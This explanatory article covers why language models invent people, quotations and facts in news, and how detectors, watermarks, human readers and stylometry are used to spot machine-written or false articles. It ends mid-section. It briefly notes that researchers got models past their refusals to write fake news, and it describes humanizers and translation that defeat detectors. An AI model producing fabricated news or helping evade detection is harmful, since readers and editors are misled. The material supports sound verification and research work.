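# Testing the factual reliability of news written by language models, and detecting fabricated articles, bylines and quotations

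## How language models produce false news articles

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and any of them can write a news article in a professional style within seconds. The article may be accurate, or it may contain invented people, quotations and events without reading any differently.

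Editors and researchers may examine a suspect article to find out whether a machine wrote it, whether its quotations are genuine, and whether its author and the people it names exist. They may also test a model by measuring how often it invents quotations and people when it writes news. Understanding how models come to invent these details helps with both tasks.

### Next-word prediction and the news genre

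Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes an early and simple case, GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, only to predict the next word from all the words before it. Later models are far larger and go through more training after this stage, but they start the same way.

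To write, the program computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. (Strictly, it works in "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Every term concerns which words tend to follow which, and no term concerns whether the finished sentence is true.

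A model also adapts to the style of the text it receives, so when given a headline, it tends to write a news story. *Don't quote me on that* (2021), a study of how journalists combine their sources, treats news writing as a highly formulaic process in which named people with quotations are a standard component. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) finds that most articles attribute about half of their sentences to sources, and that the most-used source usually accounts for about 35% of those. A model that has processed many such articles will include a byline (the line that names the author), an official who confirms the event, a resident who saw it, and a quotation, even when it has no real official or resident to quote.

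*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes an example of a false news article. The prompt was a headline and subtitle saying that the actor Joaquin Phoenix had pledged not to change his outfit between awards events and that the broadcaster Megyn Kelly had been sarcastic about it. GPT-3 wrote a story in which Phoenix had once walked a red carpet with a paper bag over his head and Kelly teased him on *The Tonight Show*, and it quoted both of them at length. Because the story was about sarcasm, the model made up a sarcastic remark and attributed it to Kelly.

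Researchers call it closed-book generation when a model writes from a headline or prompt alone. In source-grounded generation, the model works from documents that a user supplies or that it retrieves itself, for instance by searching the web. These documents can supply details for the article, but providing them does not guarantee that the model uses them.

### Hallucination and its causes

Such inventions are usually called hallucinations. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucination as fluent, grammatical output that is factually wrong or lacks support in external evidence. They separate output that contradicts its source from output that adds to it. If a police statement mentions two arrests, an article that reports three contradicts the statement. An article that says the two suspects are brothers adds a detail that might even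 be true, but the writer has no grounds for it.

The most developed explanation of why models do this comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and the later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about grading.

Pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent language, from which it can learn things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but not things that don't, such as birthdays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, compares this to a program that sorts pet photographs. With enough labelled pictures, the program will learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it to identify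 an animal's date of birth.

The formal argument turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and ask a program to say which are which. Any language model can do this job after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

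writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in the text, which pretraining tends to make small. That leaves the sorting error. When the facts follow no pattern and did not appear in the training data, the sorting error is close to one half, as in a coin toss, so twice that error is close to one.

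A simpler rule follows for arbitrary facts of this sort. After pretraining, a model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many things in a sample appear only once, many more have probably not appeared at all. National capitals appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues give dates in obituaries and details in the notes of town meetings as examples of facts that appear once, and local news relies on facts like these. The rule does not explain every error. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though published works tend to be mentioned many times. The researchers suggest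 that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove these errors, but most of the benchmarks they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

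The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while a successor got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. Hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early models, but the scores in the *Nature* paper imply that Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 28% of these questions wrongly at its default settings, and Grok 4 about 47%. Newer models have been released since.

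Other researchers emphasize different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two more explanations alongside the statistical one, and all three can be true at once. The first is a mathematical proof that every computable model must hallucinate on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says it does not know. The two sides seem to disagree about whether admitting ignorance counts as a failure. The second explanation is human preference. Developers use people's ratings to train models, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

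None of them rests on experiments with news writing. Extending them from quiz questions to articles is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because writing a news story means answering a series of small factual questions (who, how old, which street, what did she say), and an article with a blank in place of the witness looks badly done.

### Recent events, local events and private persons

On this account, the risk of false statements is greatest for subjects that the training text covers least. Recent events are the extreme case, because the text stops at some date and contains no reports of what happened afterwards. For those events, the model depends wholly on documents that someone supplies or a search finds.

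*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested the local knowledge of that year's models with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census figures, local Reddit forums and local newspapers. The best score was 56.8% on questions without numbers and 15.5% on numerical questions, although the numerical marking was strict, since an answer had to fall within 2% of the true figure. For news, it matters more that the models seldom declined to answer. GPT-4.1 answered every numerical question and got 6.2% of them right, while the older GPT-4o had the same accuracy but answered only about 40%.

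Web search did not reliably help. On the non-numerical questions, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. Gao and colleagues point out that much local information is in county newsletters and forum threads that search engines index badly. Search tools have changed since 2025, so these exact figures will be out of date, but the tools still can't find local information that was never published.

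Private people are difficult for language models because most leave little public text, and what exists may appear only once. Even published scientists can present the same problem. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Four routes to a false article

A false article can reach readers in several ways, and each requires a different check. The people and places in the examples below are made up.

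Someone may use a model to write an entirely invented story, as researchers did experimentally with the Grover model in 2019. This example describes a spill that never happened in a town that doesn't exist: *Officials in Eddermouth told 4,000 households to boil their water on Tuesday after a tanker spilled solvent into the reservoir.* Such a story is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the model has done what its user asked. Alansari and Luqman use the word only for falsehoods that neither designer nor user intended. Models often refuse outright requests for false news, but these refusals don't reliably prevent it. When Wang, Koneru and colleagues had models write such articles for a research collection, described in *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), the models refused often at first and far less after the researchers changed their procedure. In a sample of 480 articles, the researchers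 found 7 in which the model had refused, 7 in which it had pointed out that the story was fictional, and 17 in which it had corrected the falsehood. A reader can check a story like this by looking for the event, the place and the organisations in independent records.

A writer may also invent a story and sell it to an editor as reporting. The story might quote a person who doesn't exist: *"I sold the bakery and bought a narrowboat," says Maren Oddsley, 34, pouring tea in the galley.* The writer's own name may well be false too. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the freelance bylines Margaux Blanchard and Victoria Goldiee, whose articles several outlets withdrew. Personal features seldom contain a large public event that an editor could look up, so the editor has to establish that the author is real and then contact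 the people in the piece.

A language model can also add false details to a real story by an honest reporter. An article might say that *the novelist Tobias Wrenfield, who won the national fiction prize in 2011, will read at the town library on Friday*, when the reading is real but the prize is invented. The Danish newspaper Politiken had to correct similar errors about an author's awards and books in a fact box. Such details are hard to spot because the rest of the article is accurate. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programs that try to judge whether news is true. Across 6,798 synthetic articles, the best came close to a perfect score on stories that were entirely false but did much worse when falsehoods were mixed with accurate facts. The researchers mixed them deliberately, so the result applies to accidental errors only by analogy. Finding these errors is slow because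 someone has to compare each claim with the source documents and look up each name, title and date. A newsroom can estimate how much of this work to expect by measuring how often a model adds unsupported claims.

Finally, a tool's summary of what a person said may end up inside quotation marks. Suppose a mayor spends ten minutes arguing that fares should stay frozen until punctuality improves, and the article reads: *"Not a penny more until the buses run on time," Mayor Ilse Corrant told the council.* The quotation represents her views fairly, but she never said those words. Alansari and Luqman explain that summaries that paraphrase carry more risk than summaries that copy sentences, because rewording can introduce false content. In May 2026, The New York Times corrected an error of this kind involving the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. Catching this error requires comparing the quotation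 word for word with the original speech, recording or document, because confirming that the speaker exists and holds the opinion will not reveal it.

### Provenance and veracity

A text's provenance is whether a person, a model, or both wrote it, and its veracity is whether what it says is true. People and models each write both true and false texts, so knowing one property doesn't establish the other, although people often assume it does.

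| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | A reporter attends a council meeting and gets the vote right. | A reporter invents a witness to a real fire. |
| **Written by a model** | A model writes up a football match correctly from the official score sheet. | A model receives only a headline and invents a flood. |

Real articles often don't fit into a single row. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal in August 2026, and according to Tobitt a detector (a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text) rated it 100% AI. The paper's opinion editor defended it as Druckenmiller's genuine view. The detector's score doesn't show whether the piece was right about US bond buybacks.

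Software, like people, can confuse whether an article is false with whether a machine wrote it. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts news into the same four groups, true and false articles by people and by machines, and tests how unbalanced training data affects a program that detects fake news. In one test, machines wrote all the real articles in the training set and people wrote all the fake ones. The program then did very well on new articles of those two kinds, apparently because it had learned to recognise machine writing and label it real. It was less accurate on true articles by people and false articles by machines.

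## Testing whether an article was written by a machine

An editor who suspects that a model wrote an article often has only the text as evidence. The text may contain scraps of a conversation with a chatbot. If it doesn't, the editor can run it through a detector or show it to someone who knows how chatbots write. These tests only address whether a machine wrote the article, so an article that passes can still be false.

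### Leftover chatbot text

Chatbots often add remarks to the user before and after the text they write, and writers in a hurry sometimes paste those remarks into the article. Tobitt lists several examples from 2026. In May, The Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that included a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". In July, the British local news brand Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines or shorten the story further.

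Nobody writes such sentences as part of a news story, so they are direct evidence that a chatbot handled the text. It is harder to tell how much the chatbot wrote. An article on the site Space Daily began with a chatbot's statement that it had its sources and would now write the article, which suggests that it wrote the whole article. Marie Claire Australia published an article containing a chatbot's comment on the phrase "embracing his villain era". The publisher said that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording and that company policy allowed this. An article without such sentences may still be machine-written, since a careful writer deletes them.

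### How detectors work

The simplest detectors reuse the arithmetic that models write with. A program runs the finished article through a language model and records the probability that the model gives to each word, given the words before it. After "the mayor cut the", a model will give "ribbon" a high probability and "queue" a low one. Models mostly choose probable words and people choose improbable ones more often, so a high average suggests a machine. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood:

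L = (1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a detector that computes this with LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model. Some programs instead use perplexity, e^(−L), which is low when the words are predictable. They may combine it with "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies across the text.

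These methods have weaknesses. A person who writes in stock phrases can get a machine-like score, and the scoring model is rarely the one that wrote the article. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested four freely available detectors, some of which use these methods, on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. At a setting meant to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts, all four missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

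Most commercial detectors are neural networks trained on labeled texts to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Pangram, the detector that appears most often in recent research, is trained on human texts paired with closely matched machine texts, so it can't rely on subject or length to tell them apart. Its developers then look for human texts that it still flags as machine-written and train it again on those. The finished program scores each text and labels it machine-written if the score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human writing.

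Sources disagree about how GPTZero, another widely used detector, works. The research group Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* calls it a trained neural classifier. The second description is probably right for the current version, because the paper cites work by GPTZero's founders.

Watermarks work differently because the model's maker has to add them. Where several words would do equally well, a watermarking system uses a secret key to tilt the choice among them. A program with the key can then count how often the words match the pattern. Human text should match only by chance. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced such a system in August 2026. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that it builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text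 and acts only on "low-stakes" choices between words.

European law is the main reason companies mark AI-generated text. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable way, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises marks in every Claude model launched in the EU from August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

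Watermarks are still of limited use to editors. As of August 11, Anthropic had not published a tool for detecting them, according to Southern's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (2026). Even if an editor could detect a watermark, it could mean that Claude had only proofread or translated a person's writing, and heavy rewriting can remove the mark, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Someone who wants to deceive an editor can also use a model that doesn't watermark its text.

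### Grover and the missing tail

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment that explains much about why detectors work and when they fail. The researchers built a news generator called Grover, trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, and then tried to detect its output. Grover treats an article as five fields (web domain, date, authors, headline and body) and can write any of them from any combination of the others. During training, the researchers split each article's fields at random into two groups and had the model predict one group from the other. They kept a standard order within each group, so the model had to learn only 32 arrangements instead of all 120 possible orders.

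In one example, a user gives Grover a domain, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover writes the body, then an author's name, and finally a more realistic headline.

The researchers paid online workers to rate 100 articles of each kind. Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of them averaged 2.42, although its imitations of ordinary news scored lower than the real articles. The researchers asked whether each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the score mostly measures style.

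Zellers and colleagues made a detector by adding a final layer to Grover that outputs "human" or "machine", and training it on 5,000 articles of each kind. It classified 92% of articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best other detectors and 50% for guessing. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, but accuracy depended heavily on model size. The table gives the accuracy for three sizes of Grover, measured in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

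| Detector | Text by the 1.5-billion model | Text by the 355-million model | Text by the 124-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| **355 million parameters** | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| **124 million parameters** | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Whenever the generator was larger than the detector, accuracy fell to about 80% or below. With only a few articles by the largest Grover to learn from, the detector did little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to about 78% when the researchers added text from a smaller Grover to between 16 and 256 such articles.

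Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's success to the way models choose words. If a model picks from its whole vocabulary, it sometimes chooses a very unlikely word, which then becomes part of the text it has to continue. The errors build up, and the writing drifts away from normal language. Developers often prevent this by having the program keep only the most probable words at each step, stopping once their probabilities add up to some share p, such as 0.96.

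People don't write under this rule. Suppose that the model's probabilities describe human writing perfectly. A person's next word then falls inside the permitted group with probability p, and the chance that all n words of an article do so is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.96, the chance that a 500-word article by a human contains no words from the tail is about one in 700 million. On average, a human writer would use 20 such words in an article of that length, while the machine would use none. A detector can look for this absence if it can locate the start of the tail. Grover can, because it ranks words almost exactly as the generator does. A different model would place the start of the tail elsewhere, which may be why the rival detectors did worse.

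Keeping the tail of unlikely words doesn't let a forger avoid detection either, because the drift it causes is also detectable. The articles were hardest to detect when p was between about 0.94 and 0.98. This is one way a trace can arise, but current detectors may be finding something else, because modern chatbots go through much more training than Grover did and their makers don't always publish how the chatbots choose words.

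Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on such patterns in the wording, not on evidence about the world. Tal Schuster and others soon tested this weakness. Üyük, Rovó and colleagues, who built a collection of generated news in four languages with newer models, wrote in *Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines* (2024) that Grover's articles were the first collection of generated text devoted to news.

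### False positives in current detectors

Detector companies advertise almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records claims of 99.98% accuracy for Pangram and 99.76% for GPTZero. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector misses machine-written articles and how often it flags human ones, and these two error rates are quite different in independent tests.

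The companies' detectors do well on false positives. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles. They chose each detector's threshold to give the best result on those same texts, which makes all the detectors look more accurate, and 300 articles are too few to measure a rate well below 1% precisely. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts of various kinds, and in June 2026 Epoch AI tested 495 passages by bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists.

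The most relevant figure for newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old, and Pangram flagged 5 as wholly or partly machine-written. Pangram's founders co-authored the paper, but anyone with access to the same archives can repeat the test.

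| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 300 news articles | 0.08% | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| Russell and colleagues | 5,029 newspaper opinion articles | 0.10% | not tested | not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 blog, fiction and science passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts of various kinds | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |

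Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors in Epoch AI's test were on fiction, so the 4% probably overstates its error rate for news. Pangram's 0.10% on opinion articles is low, but a hundred times the 0.001% the company has reported for news. Part of the gap may come from counting "mixed" verdicts as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when only "AI" verdicts counted, but many more when "mixed" verdicts counted too. An editor should therefore treat a "mixed" verdict as much weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict.

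Older free detectors are less reliable. Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source classifier that its developers had trained on text from GPT-2, and it flagged 78% of the human-written news articles as machine-written. People who judged detectors by a tool like that had good reason to distrust them.

### Machine text that detectors miss

Detectors easily catch articles that a chatbot writes from a simple request. In Epoch AI's test, three leading models wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts. Pangram caught all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The same models also wrote 297 passages imitating real authors, after seeing five samples of each author's work. Pangram missed 10% of these, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Most of the misses were in scientific writing. On blog posts, probably the closest of the three genres to journalism, the detectors missed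 4%, 6% and 19% respectively.

Detectors fail more often on text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce scientific abstracts to key points and then write new abstracts from those points, much as a reporter might give a chatbot notes to turn into a story. The detector Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. Pangram has since retired the version tested, and newer versions may do better.

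The researchers also trained detectors to see how such failures arise. Classifiers trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Detection tended to fail where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of the models in the training data. GPT-5 caused a similar drop in detection by classifiers trained on OpenAI's earlier models, but most new releases had little effect. A detector's catch rate can therefore fall sharply when a new model is released, even if the detector hasn't changed.

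Detectors can also be expected to do worse on short texts, which give them less to count. In Jabarian and Imas's test of news passages under 50 words by Claude Opus 4, Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero 44%. Both figures are multiples of one ninth, so they appear to rest on only nine passages, but they fit that expectation. A detector is unlikely to settle whether a machine wrote a single quotation or photo caption.

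Some writers run machine text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, the detector GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram, another detector, still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

Translation can also hide machine writing. In the newspaper audit, GPT-4.1 translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, and their AI scores fell by 13% on average. The verdict changed for about one article in six, far more often from machine to human than the other way.

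Detection results are harder to interpret for articles that combine human and machine writing. For these, Pangram reports a percentage that estimates how much of the text is machine-written or machine-assisted. Readers can easily mistake this for the probability that a machine wrote the article. In August 2026, Pangram rated a Financial Times column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann 79% AI, and the newspaper added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft. An editor could not have determined from the percentage whether Hausmann had asked a model to shorten his own argument or to supply one.

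Detectors' verdicts on mixed text can also change over time. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal, who checked three of the newspaper's opinion articles that researchers had reported as AI-generated. Pangram now rated one 100% human and another 44% AI. Companies update their detectors without notice, which may explain some of the change. An editor who uses a detector should therefore record the date, the version and the exact text.

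### How well people do

In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, readers tried to tell short news articles written by the largest model from real ones. They were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of them had probably seen little machine-written text before.

People who often use chatbots for writing are much better at recognizing machine-written articles. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took nonfiction articles from The New York Times, the Associated Press and six other American publications, and had models write a counterpart to each from its headline and subheading. In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who didn't use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, roughly what guessing would produce, yet rated their confidence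 at 4 out of 5. Five people who often wrote or edited with chatbots flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones.

Over five batches, the majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or revised to sound human ("humanized"). Individual readers were less reliable. One caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none of the 30 humanized ones. Another mistook 23% of the human articles in the last batch for machine-written ones. The researchers paid each reader $2 per article, so a vote of five costs about $10, which a newspaper can afford for a disputed article but not for everything it receives.

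The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that reporters write "says" repeatedly, while models tend to write "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any unusual word and of a neutral tone. Neutral tone is a poor clue in journalism because reporters are supposed to sound neutral.

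The study had only nine readers, and the researchers recruited four of the experts because they resembled the first one who did well. The models used are also old, and newer ones tend to use different words. Even good clues only make it more likely that a machine wrote an article, since, as the Reuters Institute points out, models learned these patterns from human writing. In June 2026, the Sydney Morning Herald removed an opinion article by the academic Cath Ellis, citing its groups of three and short "It is not this. It is that" sentences. Ellis confirmed that she had used AI, but the article would have shown the same signs if she simply wrote that way.

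### Base rates

Many editors don't trust detectors. In April 2026, Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press told readers that detectors "aren't very reliable", after discovering that he had published a machine-written column. Tests show that detectors do miss machine-written articles, particularly those by new models or by writers who try to hide their use of a model, but that the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing by mistake. Even a low false positive rate can produce a troubling number of wrong flags, though, depending on how common machine-written articles are.

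Suppose a news organisation checks 10,000 articles, 5% of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written articles. The detector correctly flags 450 of the 500 machine-written articles. Of the 9,500 written by people, it wrongly flags about 10 if its false positive rate is 0.1%, and 190 if the rate is 2%. If only 0.5% of the articles are machine-written, the number of correct flags drops to 45, while the number of wrong ones hardly changes.

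| Machine-written articles | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 0.1% | 450 | about 10 | 98% |
| 500 (5%) | 2% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 0.1% | 45 | about 10 | 82% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |

The general formula, for a base rate b, a catch rate c and a false positive rate f, is

share of flags that are correct = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

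In the last row, people wrote more than four out of five of the flagged articles, even though the detector correctly classifies 98% of human articles. An editor therefore can't judge from a vendor's accuracy figure how likely a particular flag is to be correct.

Real base rates vary. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports that the news site Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest columns from three leading American newspapers in the summer of 2026. The detector labelled 10 of them, about 3%, as at least 80% AI. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of those 10 flags would be expected to be wrong. The base rate may be far lower among staff reporters with a long record at the paper, which would make a flag on one of their articles more likely to be wrong. It may be much higher among unsolicited pitches from unknown writers.

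The detector also misses some machine-written articles, 50 of the 500 in the first example. If all 500 came from a model like Muse-Glimmer and the detector caught only a fifth of them, it would miss 400. Most of its flags would still be correct, so the editor would not notice the misses.

### What a flag justifies

A flag from a good detector is a sound reason to make enquiries. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably reliable for estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written, but that he is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. He had tested it with 588 machine-written samples designed to exploit its weaknesses, including rhyme and archaic language, and it labelled 86% of them human. News articles rarely have these features, so the result is weak evidence of how Pangram performs on ordinary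 journalism. His concern about individual cases is more serious, because somebody could lose a job over one of the 10 wrong flags in the example above.

Mantzarlis suggests running a reporter's work through several detectors, but only as one part of an investigation. This helps if the editor looks for agreement between the detectors, but does harm if a flag from a single detector counts against the writer. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and found that 12% of human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one.

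An editor can also compare the article with the writer's earlier work, ask how they wrote it, and request notes or the document's revision history, which would show whether the text was typed over several hours or pasted in all at once. Pasted text isn't conclusive either, as some people write in one program and submit in another. Often the editor will never know for certain whether a machine wrote the article.

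A flag alone doesn't justify a public or private accusation. The newspaper audit carries a prominent notice that its results are not "accusations of wrongdoing", even though the people who built the detector helped write it. Members of the public are less cautious. Substack, the newsletter platform, now lets readers scan posts with Pangram, and CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes a critic who thinks the tool is good for "virtue signaling and witch hunts".

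Even when a writer admits to using AI, whether they did anything wrong depends on what they had agreed to. Hausmann's column broke the Financial Times' code, which prohibits AI in the writing process. The Wall Street Journal had published no such rule for contributors, and less than two weeks later it stood by Druckenmiller's column.

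## Why writing style does not show whether an article is true

People's style tends to change when they lie, so an editor who can't determine who wrote an article may still hope to tell from its wording whether it is false. Stylometry, which infers things about a text from measurable features of its style, has long helped to identify authors. In 1963, Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to predict who had written a group of historical documents. Later researchers tried to detect lies with the same methods.

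*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work on detecting deception from language. Mihalcea and Strapparava found in 2009 that some words are more common in true statements and others in false ones. In 2011, Ott and others studied deceptive reviews with richer measures, such as how often the writer uses each part of speech. Further studies covered political statements, social media posts and short news reports. The usual explanation for their success is that lying changes a person's language.

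Schuster and colleagues doubted that machine-written falsehoods would have stylistic cues that let a program find them without checking facts. A person who lies knows that the statement is false, and this may affect the wording, but a language model picks each word by the same procedure whether the sentence is true or false.

### True and false answers from one model

To test this, the researchers needed true and false text from the same model. They took CNN articles from a collection that pairs each article with questions about it, added a question to the end of each article, and had the news generator Grover write a one-sentence answer. One article reported that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernandez, had defended a tax on grain exports. The question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. Grover's answer was Hilda Duhalde, who opposed the president, but the correct answer was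 Fernandez.

Annotators threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense and marked the rest true or false, counting an answer as false if any part of it was. The researchers also deleted the sentence containing the right answer from each article, so that a program couldn't look it up. The true answers represent the suggestions an honest person would keep from a writing tool, and the false ones represent those a malicious person would keep from the same tool.

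Schuster and colleagues then retrained Grover's detector to tell the true answers from the false ones. It got 71% right, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of that improvement came from answer length, since a simple program that looked only at length scored 56%. Longer answers contain more claims, so they are more likely to include a false one. If each claim has a 20% chance of being false, an answer with three claims has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of being false. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the retrained detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

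Two volunteers also judged about 100 examples. The researchers scored them with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of answers flagged as false that really are false) and recall (the share of false answers that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge has an F1 score of 1, and a judge who does badly on either measure gets a low score. Here the researchers calculated F1 separately for the false and true answers, then averaged the two. The volunteer who had only the text scored 0.68, slightly below the program's 0.71. The volunteer who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. This large difference is what one would expect if the facts matter more than the wording, but each score comes from one person, and the second volunteer may have been a better judge.

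### Adding and removing "not"

For their other dataset, the researchers made true articles false with small edits. They deleted "not" or "no" from some sentences in New York Times articles and inserted the same number of these words elsewhere, choosing places where the language model GPT-2 gave the added word a high probability. In an altered report on her confirmation hearing, Betsy DeVos suggested that some school officials should *not* be allowed to carry guns to defend against grizzly bears.

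With two such changes in an article, the retrained detector was right 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance because half of the articles were altered. Accuracy rose to 65% with six changes and stayed there with ten. Even with ten changes, the detector missed just over half of the altered articles.

These figures probably make the task look slightly harder than it was. When the negations were highlighted, people judging the articles with two changes recognized 91% of the originals but only 59% of the altered versions. The researchers examined the altered articles that people had missed and found that the added "not" had really changed the meaning in only 60% of them. The rest were labeled false even though their meaning hadn't really changed, so no judge could have done well on them. A person also wrote nearly every word of these articles, so the test shows that a small false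 edit leaves little trace in the style, but not how a model writes when it invents a whole story.

### The same detector on authorship

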